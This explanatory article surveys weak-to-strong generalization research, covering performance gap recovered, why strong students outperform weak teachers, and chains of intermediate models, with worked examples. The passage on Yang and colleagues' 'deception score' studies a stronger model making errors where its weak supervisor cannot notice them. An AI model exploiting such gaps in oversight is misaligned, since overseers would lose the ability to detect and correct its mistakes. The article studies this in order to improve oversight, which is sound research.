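# Chains, ensembles and easy labels: getting more from weak supervision of stronger models

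## Training a strong model on a weak teacher's labels

In weak-to-strong generalization, a capable model learns from a less capable model's answers and ends up more accurate than that model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, named the pattern and set out the experiment that later work has reused. The less capable model is the weak teacher (many papers write "weak supervisor"), and the more capable one is the student. The student is usually more accurate than its teacher but less accurate than it would be if it had learned from correct answers.

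Researchers study this pattern because they worry about oversight. Developers steer language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's outputs and further training makes the highly rated kind more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell a good output from a bad one. Burns and colleagues describe a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A person could not reliably judge whether such code does what the user asked for or is safe to run, and so could not rate it dependably. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement accompanying the paper, calls people in that position "weak supervisors".

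OpenAI's researchers had no such model to study in 2023, so they used a small model in place of the human overseer and a large model in place of the system that the overseer cannot check. The experimenters have the correct answers, which real overseers would not, so they can measure how much the large model learned. The setup needs no human raters and works with any pair of models on any task with known answers. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported results from the same kind of experiment.

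### The standard experiment

The experiment starts from pretrained models. These have learned to predict text from very large amounts of it, but nobody has yet adapted them to a particular task. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on labelled examples, does the adapting. A label is the answer that goes with an example, such as "correct" or "incorrect" for a proposed answer to a science question, or the best next move for a chess position. The procedure has four steps:

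1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on examples with correct labels. This model is the weak teacher.
2. Run the weak teacher on new examples that it did not train on, and keep its predictions, errors included. These predictions are the weak labels.
3. Fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on the new examples with the weak labels. The student gets no correct labels at any point.
4. Fine-tune a second copy of the same large model on correct labels. The score of this copy is the ceiling.

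The experimenters then score the weak teacher, the student and the ceiling model on one test set with correct labels.

Step 2 uses new examples because a model tends to do better on examples it trained on, so labels for those would make the teacher look stronger than it is. For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, trained the teacher on one half and had it label the other. They kept related items, such as several candidate answers to one question, in the same half. For chess, they used 50,000 puzzles to train the teacher, another 50,000 for the student and 5,000 for the test.

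In the language tasks, the student received soft labels, which are the teacher's probabilities (such as 80% "correct") and so carry some information about the teacher's uncertainty. In chess, the student received only the move that the teacher rated most likely, which does not show how uncertain the teacher was.

The teacher-student gap is the difference in size, training compute or ability between the two models. Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. Later experiments often use smaller, openly available models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the Anthropic work, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters teach one with 4 billion. They wanted a clear gap, a teacher that does better than guessing, and fine-tuning runs of under two hours. They also added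 a second test set of examples that were harder than the training data or came from other sources.

### Performance gap recovered

A student's accuracy is hard to interpret without the ceiling. A score of 75% is close to the best possible if the same model reaches 76% with correct labels, and a long way off if it reaches 95%. Researchers therefore report the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student score − weak teacher score) / (ceiling − weak teacher score)

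If a weak teacher scores 60%, its student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has gained 15 of the 30 available points, so PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. PGR would be 0 if the student scored 60%, no better than the teacher, and 1 if it scored 90%, as though its labels had all been correct. PGR is negative if the student does worse than its teacher.

The ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels, which is 90% in the example. PGR measures how much of this attainable performance the weak labels brought out, so it ignores the questions the model gets wrong even when trained on correct labels.

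In an image-recognition experiment by Burns and colleagues, the weak teacher was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 57.8%. A stronger student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 41.5%. The stronger student's PGR was lower, despite its higher accuracy, because it had a larger gap to recover. Comparisons between students of different ability therefore need the underlying scores as well as the PGR. PGR also has other flaws, such as instability when the gap is small.

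In the 2023 experiments, PGR was positive in virtually every setting, but it was usually well below 1 and varied widely between tasks and model sizes. Plain methods have done no better in more recent work. Two of Anthropic's researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Anthropic then set nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the same problem as automated researchers, and they reached 0.97, though only for one small pair of models and on the data used in the search. When the company tried one of the resulting methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, it found no statistically significant improvement.

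### Why the student can beat its teacher

Step 3 trains the student to match the teacher's labels even where they are wrong, so it seems that the student could at best be as accurate as the teacher.

Burns and colleagues attribute the result to the student's pretraining, which has already given it useful internal representations of many tasks. A model that can write complicated code, for instance, probably also represents whether a piece of code follows an instruction. Because the student doesn't have to learn the task from scratch, the weak labels only have to indicate which task it is, and they can do that even with many errors.

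Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence for this account in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their students were copies of two open language models of about 7 billion parameters, saved at successive points during pretraining (154 copies of Pythia and 317 of OLMo). Their teachers were models of about 1 billion parameters, and the tasks were to predict which of two replies is more helpful or more harmless. The earliest copies, roughly the first 15 for Pythia, failed to beat the teacher. Later copies beat it, and their accuracy then levelled off. Every copy of a model has the same size and architecture, so greater capacity cannot explain the change.

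Yao and colleagues also found that a copy made a better student when a linear rule could already predict the right answer from its internal representations. This is less surprising given that the students were themselves linear layers on top of fixed representations, so the two measurements have much in common.

The weak teacher may start out better at the task than the strong student, because it has been fine-tuned on correct labels and the student has not. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, ask how a student with 60% accuracy can learn from a teacher with 70% and finish at 75%. They attribute the gain to complementary knowledge, meaning that the two models get different questions right and training combines part of what each can do. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a similar effect in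 a mathematical model, where the teacher passes on an easier, specialised skill and the student keeps harder skills from pretraining that the teacher never had.

A simple geometric case shows how errors can drop out along the way. Suppose that the student can express only certain functions of the input, namely the weighted sums of its pretrained features, and that the correct answer is one of them. Training on the weak labels finds the expressible function that lies closest to those labels. The teacher's error then splits into a part that the student can express and a part, at right angles to it, that the student cannot. The student inherits the expressible part and drops the rest. With mean squared errors the parts simply add up:

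teacher's error = expressible part + inexpressible part

student's error = expressible part

In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) established a link between a student's gain over its teacher and its disagreement with the teacher. For example, if the teacher's error is 10 and the student can express 4 of it, the student ends with an error of 4. Its gain of 6 equals the mean squared difference between its predictions and the teacher's.

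According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026), a student that cannot fully represent the correct answer has some error even when trained on correct labels, which reduces its gain over the teacher. If this error is larger than the part of the teacher's error that the student does not copy, the student does worse than its teacher. This fits the failure of the barely pretrained copies. However, the calculation holds for a linear layer on fixed features, and fine-tuning a whole language model breaks its assumptions.

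Pretraining is one of several proposed explanations. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups earlier theories by what they assume about the student: greater capacity than its teacher, heavier regularization (constraints that keep a model from fitting its labels too closely), or training that stops early. Yao and colleagues accept that the effect can arise in such ways without pretraining, but they consider pretraining the central factor in large language models.

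Pretraining may also make the experiment too easy. Language models learn from text that contains much human work on the tested tasks, such as school science questions. There would be no such examples of abilities beyond the human level, and Burns and colleagues expect that these abilities could be harder to bring out. The image experiment partly addresses this concern, since its students saw no classification labels during pretraining and still recovered about half of the gap.

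### What holds the student back

The student also learns the teacher's mistakes. With unlimited weak labels and no other guidance, it should in principle reproduce the teacher exactly, giving a PGR of 0. In practice training ends long before that, but Burns and colleagues found clear signs of copying. Students often agreed with their teachers on a larger share of test examples than the teachers got right. If a teacher is right on 70% of examples and the student agrees with it on 85%, they must make the same mistake on at least 15%.

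The student copies the teacher more as training goes on. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best point would have raised PGR on the language tasks by about 15 percentage points compared with the end of training. Finding that point requires correct labels, which the method is supposed to do without. Stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels peaks needs no correct labels, but it missed about 10 of those 15 points.

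The student's accuracy depends on the kind of errors in its labels as well as their number. Burns and colleagues compared sets of weak labels with equal accuracy. When they made the errors by flipping correct labels at random, the student was much more accurate than its labels. Random errors follow no rule the student could learn, and across many examples the correct labels outweigh them. When the teacher was a simpler version of the student, using a subset of the same features, its errors were systematic and easy to fit, and the student improved little. In an extreme test, they wrote the teacher's answer into every question so that the student could copy it. Average PGR fell to 0.002, from around 0.2 on the unaltered tasks.

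Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones did, but this may not hold when the overseers are human. Because language models learn from human writing, future ones may predict human mistakes far better than today's students predict those of a small model. Burns and colleagues list this among the main reasons their results could be too optimistic.

### Chains, ensembles and easy labels

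Three extensions of the experiment each address a different weakness of training on one teacher's labels.

- **A gap too wide to cross at once.** In a chain, which Burns and colleagues call bootstrapping, the weak teacher trains a slightly larger model. That model labels new data for the next larger one, and so on up to the final student.
- **One teacher's particular errors.** An ensemble combines the outputs of several weak teachers into one set of labels. Where the teachers make different mistakes, the others can outvote the one that is wrong.
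- **Wrong labels on hard examples.** A weak teacher tends to label easy examples well and hard ones badly. Easy-to-hard generalization does without the hard labels: the student trains only on easy examples with correct labels, and the test is whether it can then do the harder ones.

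## How recovery differs by task and by student size

Chains, ensembles and easy labels address different problems, and a given task may have only one of these problems. The work therefore starts by training one student on one weak teacher's labels and measuring how performance gap recovered (PGR) varies across teacher-student pairs. A chain of several small steps may do better than one large step if PGR is high for small teacher-student gaps and low for large ones, but it is unlikely to help if PGR is low even for small gaps.

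To show how recovery varies with model size, the baseline needs at least two teachers and several student sizes. The gap can widen because the student gets larger or because the teacher gets smaller, and on some tasks these changes have opposite effects on performance gap recovered (PGR). Recording each student's score before any fine-tuning also helps, since weak labels can leave a strong model worse than before.

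### The three tasks in the founding experiments

Burns and colleagues measured this baseline on three kinds of task.

- For the language tasks, they took 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, and turned them all into yes-or-no questions. A multiple-choice question became several items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer. Both classes were about equally common, so guessing gives 50%.
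- For chess, the model read the moves of a game up to the puzzle position and wrote the best next move. A position usually allows many moves, so guessing rarely works.
- The preference data came from OpenAI's own training of ChatGPT. Each item held two replies to the same conversation, and the task was to predict which one a human rater had preferred. A model that does this is called a reward model, and RLHF uses its scores as the training signal.

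Some of the difference between tasks may also come from their training schedules. Models went through the language data twice, with early stopping based on the weak labels. They went through the chess puzzles five times and the preference data once, without early stopping.

### Three patterns of recovery

On the language tasks, median PGR across the datasets rose with the size of both the student and the teacher. It was above 20% even when a very weak teacher trained a student with many orders of magnitude more compute, and it was often above 50% for the largest students. It was about 25% for the smallest teacher paired with the largest student. The effect of a wider gap between teacher and student therefore depended on whether the gap came from a larger student or a smaller teacher.

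On chess, PGR was above 40% when the gap between teacher and student was small, but close to zero for the smallest teachers. For any given teacher, it fell as the student grew. As in the image experiment, part of this fall comes from the formula, because a stronger student has a larger gap to recover.

The formula is only part of the explanation, because some of the chess students lost ability. The pretraining data included games between players rated 1800 Elo or higher, so the larger models could already solve some puzzles without fine-tuning. When the teacher was much weaker, some students scored lower than the same model without fine-tuning. PGR does not reveal this loss because it compares a student with its teacher, not with its own starting point.

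Recovery was lowest on the preference data. PGR was usually around 10% and almost never passed 20%, even when teacher and student were fairly close in compute. This task was also the closest to how developers train assistants. Burns and colleagues took the result as evidence that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

They left open why recovery was so much better on the language tasks than on the preference task, but two of their experiments offer clues. One tested prompting on seven of the language tasks. Prompting the largest models with five solved examples was competitive with fine-tuning on many of those tasks. The knowledge was evidently easy to bring out, perhaps because similar questions had appeared in the pretraining data, so the models needed little from the weak labels.

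The other experiment was meant to make the preference task more familiar to the student. Before training on weak labels, the student learned to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without seeing which replies the raters preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, measured against a ceiling model with the same extra training. Some of the gain may have come from the replies themselves, because people or stronger models had written some of them.

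### Agreement with the teacher's errors

A student can improve on its teacher only by disagreeing with it, and larger students disagreed more often on all three tasks. On the language tasks, the drop in agreement was especially large on examples the teacher got wrong.

This is surprising because a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it receives. One proposed explanation is that pretrained models may struggle to reproduce the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least from the limited data used in fine-tuning.

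For a yes-or-no task, agreement determines accuracy exactly. If the teacher is wrong and the student disagrees, the student must be right, so:

student accuracy = (share the teacher gets right × agreement on those) + (share the teacher gets wrong × disagreement on those)

Suppose the teacher is right on 70% of examples, and the student agrees with it on 95% of these. If the student also agrees with 70% of the teacher's errors, its accuracy is 0.665 + 0.09, or 75.5%. If a larger student agrees with only 50% of the errors, its accuracy is 0.665 + 0.15, or 81.5%.

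The calculation doesn't apply to chess, because a student that rejects its teacher's bad move may choose another bad move. Agreement can then fall while accuracy stays flat. Lower agreement doesn't guarantee a higher PGR on a yes-or-no task either, because the student may also reject more of the teacher's correct answers, and a larger student is measured against a higher ceiling. On the preference data, agreement fell as student size increased, but PGR remained low.

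A baseline run should record the student's agreement with the teacher separately for examples the teacher gets right and examples it gets wrong, because the overall figure mixes useful imitation of the teacher with copying of its mistakes.

### Training for too long

Students also copy their teachers more as training goes on, but how much this hurts accuracy depends on the compute gap between them. On the preference data, students close to their teachers in compute usually kept improving until the end, and accuracy peaked early mainly when the gap was wider. Because these students had seen each example at most once, they were learning the general pattern of the teacher's mistakes rather than memorizing particular examples over repeated passes, as in ordinary overfitting.

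Stopping training at the best moment would have added only about 5 percentage points of PGR on the preference data, compared with 15 on the language tasks. Both figures may be slightly too high, since the best of many noisy test scores is partly luck. Even 5 points is a small part of the shortfall on the preference data, so most of that shortfall must have another cause.

Yao and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall with artificial data in which the correct answer depended on a single direction. They varied how closely the student's starting point matched that direction, as a stand-in for the quality of pretraining. Students with a good start (a correlation of 0.7 or more) quickly beat the teacher, but their error then gradually rose back toward the teacher's level over 2,000 training steps. A student with a poor start (a correlation of 0.1) never beat the teacher.

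Early stopping helps only if the student was more accurate at some point during training than at the end. This is worth checking for at least a few pairs of models by plotting accuracy on a small set of correctly labeled examples over the course of training.

### Later results on preference data

More recent experiments show that PGR on preference tasks is not always about 10%. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on six public datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion, and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion to supervise one with 8 billion.

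With plain training on weak labels, the Llama student beat its teacher on all six datasets, by 1.0 to 4.9 percentage points of accuracy. Its PGR ranged from 32% to 146%. A PGR above 100% means the student did better than the copy trained on human labels, possibly because human preference labels also contain errors. The Qwen student beat its teacher on three datasets and trailed it on the other three by up to 3.1 points.

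These teachers were much closer to their students than the weakest teachers in the OpenAI experiments, which may explain part of the better recovery. The small gaps also made PGR unreliable. For the Qwen pair, it ranged from −89% to about 1,000%. The 1,000% figure came from a gain of only 0.82 points, so the ceiling was less than a tenth of a point above the teacher. When teacher and ceiling are this close, the gain in percentage points is the better measure.

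Le and colleagues then tested each student on the other datasets in the same category, which had different prompts and raters. Students trained on weak labels almost always matched or beat their teachers, but they fell 6.4 points short of the ceiling on average, compared with 1.0 point on the dataset they had trained on.

Weak labels accounted for only 1.15 of those 6.4 points. The remaining 5.2 points were missing even when the student trained on correct labels from the same source. A student can thus do well on held-out examples from its own dataset and still judge other conversations poorly, and better labels for the original dataset would fix only a small part of the problem.

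Early stopping also helped in the one setting where Le and colleagues compared remedies, a Llama student trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset. A stopping rule based on validation data from that dataset raised the student's lead over its teacher from 1.7 to 2.5 points, and its lead on Anthropic's helpfulness data from 1.5 to 3.8 points. A penalty that kept the student's internal representations close to their pretrained state worked better, giving leads of 3.6 and 8.2 points.

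Both results are consistent with the idea that long training on weak labels overwrites useful knowledge from pretraining. But the datasets differ in several ways, so the experiments can't show that overwriting is the only cause of poor transfer.

### Several skills at once

The OpenAI experiments measured one task at a time, but an assistant needs many skills. In *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025) trained students on eight datasets together, covering skills such as mathematics, planning, reasoning about time and fact-checking. Their models had 0.5, 1.8, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and each of the three smaller models taught the next larger one.

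A student trained on all eight skills did about as well on average as separate students trained on one skill each. The skills were also largely independent. When the researchers replaced the mathematics labels with worse ones from a smaller teacher, performance on the other skills hardly changed, and removing the mathematics data altogether did not harm it either. This suggests that people planning such training can set a baseline and choose a remedy for each skill separately.

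Zhou and colleagues also found that students gained more over their teachers when the models were small. They measured the gain in average score, whereas OpenAI measured PGR, which may explain why their finding seems to contradict OpenAI's result on language tasks. The size ratio between student and teacher also shrinks along the series, from 3.6 for the 1.8-billion-parameter student to 1.75 for the 7-billion-parameter one. The larger students may have gained less because they had a smaller gap to recover.

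The researchers then tested whether a student could keep improving by itself. They had the trained student relabel its training data and trained a second version of the strong model on the new labels. The second version did worse than the first. Training on a mixture of the teacher's and student's labels worked better than training on the student's labels alone, but worse than training on the teacher's labels.

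Zhou and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. The student was right more often than its teacher, but it also rejected some of the teacher's correct labels. Training the student on its own answers then reinforced its existing predictions and made the data less varied.

However, the student relabelled the same examples it had trained on, so it could pass on some of the teacher's errors that it had already absorbed. In a chain, each model labels new examples and the next model is larger. The result is therefore evidence against having a student retrain on its own labels, but weaker evidence about chains.

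In another of their tests, the researchers got the best student performance by keeping only the correct weak labels, and performance dropped as they put wrong ones back in. This filter requires knowing the correct answers, so it can't be used in practice, but the result shows how much a method for finding trustworthy labels could help.

### Written answers

So far the teacher has supplied a judgement or, in chess, a single move. When it supplies whole written answers, plain training can seriously damage the student. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) used a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to teach one with 7 billion, both already trained as assistants. It scored each model by how often its answers won comparisons, averaged over two chat benchmarks, so there was no ceiling and no PGR.

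The larger model started at 35.2%. Training on the smaller model's answers lowered it to 23.4%, almost exactly the smaller model's level. Preference training raised the smaller model to 37.8%, but a student trained on these new answers reached only 35.9%. The student did not clearly beat its teacher in either case. A written answer probably gives the student much more to copy than a yes-or-no label does, because it contains the teacher's style and reasoning as well as its conclusion.

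The method proposed in the paper tries to remove the teacher's general weaknesses from its answers. It compares two versions of the weak model, one from before preference training and one from after it. While writing an answer, it scores each candidate for the next token (a word or part of a word) as follows:

score = (1 − α) × log(probability after / probability before) + α × log(probability after)

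The first term favours tokens that preference training made more likely. The second keeps the answer close to what the trained version would normally write, and α, a number between 0 and 1, balances the two. The method also rules out tokens to which the trained version assigns a much lower probability than its top choice. The student first trains on the resulting answers and then learns to prefer them to its own answers. This brought the 7-billion-parameter model to 52.7%.

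Gains from the method were larger when the size gap between teacher and student was smaller. A 7-billion-parameter student learned more from a teacher of its own size than from one with 1.5 billion parameters, although a teacher of equal size is not a weak teacher. Gains were also larger when a 3-billion model taught a 7-billion one than when a 1.5-billion model taught a 3-billion one, but this is weak evidence for an effect of student size because the teacher changed too.

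The student's gains also depend on the teacher's abilities. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a small model specialised in mathematics trained a stronger student. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores each token. The training covered only mathematics, but the student's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 38.9% to 54.4%, above the teacher's 51.8%.

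On IFBench, a test of following instructions, the student's score fell from 26.3% to 25.9%. The teacher scored 26.0%, so it had no advantage to pass on. A modified version of the method scored slightly higher on both tests, at 56.5% and 27.0%, but differences of about one point on IFBench are too small to support a firm conclusion.

Weak teachers can also help during pretraining, though the benefit again depends on the measure and the size of the student. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) trained teachers and students on the same amount of text, 50 billion tokens, and varied only their sizes. Smaller teachers improved larger students on downstream tasks and at predicting unfamiliar kinds of text. The results were worse on text like the training data, particularly for large students. Every smaller teacher made the largest student, which had 8 billion parameters, worse at predicting such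 text.

### From the baseline to a remedy

The table lists what may be worth trying, given these patterns. The first three rows are based on the OpenAI experiments and the last row on *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, which reports win rates instead of PGR. The last column is an inference from the trends, except for chess, where a chain did raise PGR.

| Task type | As the student grows | As the gap widens | What to try |
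|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no language questions | PGR rises, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises or holds steady with a larger student, and falls with a smaller teacher | Combine teachers that make different errors; a chain has less to add |
| Chess puzzles | PGR falls for a given teacher | PGR falls from above 40% to near zero | A chain of small steps |
| Human preferences between replies | PGR stays low, at about 10% | PGR is rarely above 20%, even for small gaps | More trustworthy labels before shorter steps; test on other datasets |
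| Written chat answers | Gains in win rate may increase | Gains in win rate shrink | A teacher closer in size, with better answers to train on |

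## Passing supervision up a chain of intermediate models

The chess results are the best reason to try a chain, because student models recovered a much larger share of a small performance gap than of a large one.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea predates the experiments. In *Iterated Amplification*, a 2018 series of online posts about AI alignment, Paul Christiano considers how people could oversee a system much smarter than they are. One option is to build up the overseer in stages. An agent with enough time to think can check the work of a slightly smarter one, which can then check the work of the next.

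*Capability amplification* (2019), one of the posts in the series, illustrates a single stage with a question-answering system that can't answer whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. A person can still work it out by asking the system how much of each dissolves in a litre of water. The system's answers are 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar, so sugar is about six times as soluble. The person and the system together form an "amplified" system, which is better than the original. Its judgements guide the training of a new system, and the process repeats.

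Christiano used to call this process bootstrapping, a name Burns and colleagues later gave to their chains. However, his version strengthens the overseer before every step, so each new system is at most as good as the amplified system that trains it. In the later experiments, each model labels data without help, and the next model has to do better than the labels it is trained on. The original argument therefore gives only limited support to these simpler chains.

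### How to run a chain

A chain needs a series of pretrained models of increasing size, M1 → M2 → … → Mn. M1 is the weak teacher and Mn is the final student.

1. Fine-tune M1 on examples with correct labels.
2. Have M1 label a new set of examples, and fine-tune M2 on these labels.
3. Have M2 label a set of examples that it did not train on, and fine-tune M3 on these labels. Continue in the same way up to Mn.
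4. For comparison, fine-tune a second copy of Mn directly on M1's labels and a third copy on correct labels.
5. Score every model on the same test set, including the intermediate ones.

Only M1 and the ceiling model are trained on correct labels. Every other model in the chain starts from its pretrained state and is trained on labels from the model just below it. M3 is never trained on M1's labels, but it can still pick up errors that M2 learned from M1.

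Burns and colleagues used 50,000 new chess puzzles for each step. If examples are scarce, two sets are enough. Yang, Shen and colleagues (*Super(ficial)-Alignment*, 2024) trained the weak teacher on 4,000 correctly labelled examples and had it label a second set of 4,000. They then trained the intermediate model on the second set and had it label the first set for the final student, so no model labelled examples it had trained on.

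There is no formula for the number of steps or the model sizes. Burns and colleagues used three steps, with two intermediate sizes between the weak teacher and the final student. Yang and colleagues used two steps and tried every available model as the intermediate one. The single-teacher baseline can help in choosing intermediate sizes, which should keep each step within the range where PGR was high.

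Each extra step adds a round of labelling and a fine-tuning run. *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes a way to estimate which weak labels are reliable before training starts. It lists chains among the methods that often need several teachers, repeated queries or complex pipelines.

### The chess result

Burns and colleagues compared three-step chains with direct training on chess puzzles. As the student grew larger relative to its teacher, accuracy levelled off with direct training but kept rising with a chain. The chain also raised PGR, especially for the largest students, and was the best method they found for chess.

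The chain used 150,000 weakly labeled puzzles over its three steps, compared with 50,000 for direct training. The extra data probably doesn't explain the result, because the final student trained on 50,000 puzzles in both cases. Training a student directly on 150,000 of M1's labels would be a useful check, although the extra labels might just lead it to copy M1 more closely.

In preliminary experiments, Burns and colleagues found that chains helped much less outside chess, with only small improvements on the language tasks and none on the preference data. They attributed the difference to how PGR changed as the gap between teacher and student widened. It fell on chess, which gave small steps an advantage, but rose or stayed roughly constant on the other tasks, so they saw less reason to expect a benefit there. They concluded that chains are worth investigating but that simple chains alone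 will not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

On the language tasks, an auxiliary confidence loss worked much better with only one teacher-to-student step. This extra term in the training objective rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak labels. For the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. A chain for this kind of task is therefore worth using only if it outperforms this simpler method as well as plain training.

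### When a chain should win

Some invented numbers show how the size of each step affects the result. Suppose that the weak teacher M1 scores 30%, and that the ceilings for M2, M3 and M4 are 45%, 60% and 75%. If each small step recovers 60% of its gap, the chain works as follows:

- M2 has a gap of 15 points to recover (from 30 to 45). It gains 9 and scores 39%.
- M3 has a gap of 21 points (from 39 to 60). It gains 12.6 and scores 51.6%.
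- M4 has a gap of 23.4 points (from 51.6 to 75). It gains about 14 and scores 65.6%.

If M4 learns directly from M1 and recovers only 10% of the full 45-point gap, it scores 34.5%. The table compares this case, which resembles chess, with two others.

| PGR of each small step | PGR of the direct step | M2 | M3 | M4 through the chain | M4 directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 39.0% | 51.6% | 65.6% | 34.5% |
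| 30% | 60% | 34.5% | 42.2% | 52.0% | 57.0% |
| 50% | 50% | 37.5% | 48.8% | 61.9% | 52.5% |

In the second row, the large step recovers a much greater share of its gap than the small steps do, and direct training does better. In the third row, all steps recover the same share, but the chain finishes more than 9 points ahead of direct training because each later step can recover some of what the earlier steps missed.

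The advantage holds for any constant rate of recovery between 0 and 100%. Let q be the share of the gap that a single step fails to recover. If the ceilings are evenly spaced, as they are here, then:

share missed by direct training = q

share missed by a three-step chain = (q + q² + q³) / 3

Because q is less than 1, q² and q³ are smaller than q, so the chain always misses less. With q = 0.5, direct training misses 50% of the full gap and the chain misses about 29%.

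The explanation from Burns and colleagues is incomplete, because a chain should help even when PGR does not change with the gap. If every step recovered 10% of its gap, the usual figure on the preference data, a three-step chain would recover about 19% of the full gap, nearly twice as much as direct training. However, the chain brought no improvement in the preliminary experiments.

One possible reason is that PGR depends on the sizes of both models as well as on the gap between them. On the language tasks, PGR rose with the size of the teacher and of the student, so the first steps of a chain, which use the smallest models, recover the least. This could remove much of the chain's advantage. A three-step chain needs a PGR of about 14% at each step to match a direct PGR of 25%, and about 31% to match a direct PGR of 50%.

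Measurement noise may also hide a small benefit. For example, if the weak teacher is 10 points below the ceiling, raising PGR from 10% to 19% adds only 0.9 points of accuracy.

The calculation also assumes that a model trained through the chain teaches as well as a normally trained one. The baseline PGR values come from teachers trained on correct labels. In a chain, M2 was trained on M1's labels and has already learned some of M1's errors. Those errors were easy enough for one pretrained model to learn, so another may learn them too. In the geometric account of weak-to-strong training, M3 can improve on M2 only by dropping errors that M3 cannot represent.

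The weak results on language and preference tasks cast doubt on this assumption but do not disprove it. A more direct test would compare two versions of M2 with the same accuracy, one trained on M1's labels and the other on a smaller number of correct labels. If M3 learns less from the first version, the errors passed up the chain are especially harmful.

### Preference training with a competing goal

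Yang and colleagues found some benefit from chains in a different kind of preference training. They worried that a student might behave well on examples within its teacher's knowledge and badly on examples outside it. To study this, they trained the student on two goals that can conflict, harmlessness and helpfulness. A weaker model labeled which of two replies was more harmless, and humans labeled which was more helpful on another 4,000 examples.

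The final student was Mistral-7B, and the weak teachers came from two older model families, GPT-2 and OPT. For each teacher, the researchers tried every model between it and Mistral as the single intermediate model. They introduced the helpfulness goal only in the last step, when the intermediate model taught Mistral.

They trained the models with SimPO, a method that fine-tunes a language model to make the preferred reply more likely than the rejected one. The preference experiments in the OpenAI paper trained reward models instead.

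To measure the problem, Yang and colleagues defined a deception score. They first found the test examples that the student got right when it trained only on harmlessness but got wrong when it also trained on helpfulness. They then calculated how many of these lost examples the strong model knew and the weak teacher did not:

deception score = lost examples known only to the strong model / all lost examples

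Here, a model "knows" an example if a copy trained on correct labels gives the right answer with at least 75% confidence. Suppose adding the helpfulness goal makes the student get 200 examples wrong that it would otherwise get right. If the strong model knows 80 of these and the weak teacher does not, the deception score is 80/200, or 0.4.

Chains gave higher accuracy than direct training and consistently lower deception scores. The researchers suggest that the intermediate model's knowledge covers some examples that the weak teacher's does not, leaving fewer on which the student's errors would go unnoticed. They always calculated the score from the original weak teacher's knowledge, so the lower scores did not come from substituting a more knowledgeable teacher in the formula.

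The researchers also tried keeping only the labels that the weak teacher got right with high confidence, but this did not improve the deception score. They describe the benefit of chains as real but limited.

Each result comes from a single training run, so some differences may be due to chance. The score is also a share, so it can fall even when the student loses more of the examples that only the strong model gets right. If the number of those examples rose from 80 to 90 while the total number of lost examples rose from 200 to 300, the score would fall from 0.4 to 0.3.

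The word "deception" also suggests intent, which the score cannot establish. Weak labels are less reliable where the teacher has low confidence, so the student may learn the harmlessness goal less well on those examples. A competing goal could then change its answers there more easily, even if the student does not represent what its teacher knows.

Direct training was a weak baseline in this setting. Even without the helpfulness goal, students taught by the two smallest GPT-2 models did worse than their teachers, and students of better teachers did not consistently beat theirs. Chains therefore had more room to help than they would where direct training works well.

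### Written answers in a new style

Chains gave less protection when the weak teacher supplied whole written answers. In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) used weak models to teach stronger ones to answer questions like a pirate. The weak answers usually have the right style, but many contain factual errors. For example, one weak model named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman as the actor who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. An ideal student would learn the style and keep its own, more accurate knowledge.

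In the two-step chain, a weak model trained GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then trained GPT-4o-mini. The researchers ran the chain with each of four weak models: Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B. GPT-4o rated the final student's answers from 1 to 10, separately for content and style. The test questions came from shortened, 100-question versions of the TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval benchmarks.

Somerstep and colleagues compared the chain with two other methods:

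- **Refinement.** The strong model sees a few weak answers as examples and writes its own answers to the training questions. The researchers then fine-tune it on these new answers.
- **Mixed answers.** Each training question appears twice, once with the weak model's answer and once with the strong model's own answer. This was a substitute for the auxiliary confidence loss, which the researchers could not use because they had no access to the weights of the GPT models.

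The table gives the average rating across the four weak models.

| Method | TruthfulQA content | TruthfulQA style | AlpacaEval content | AlpacaEval style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Refinement | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
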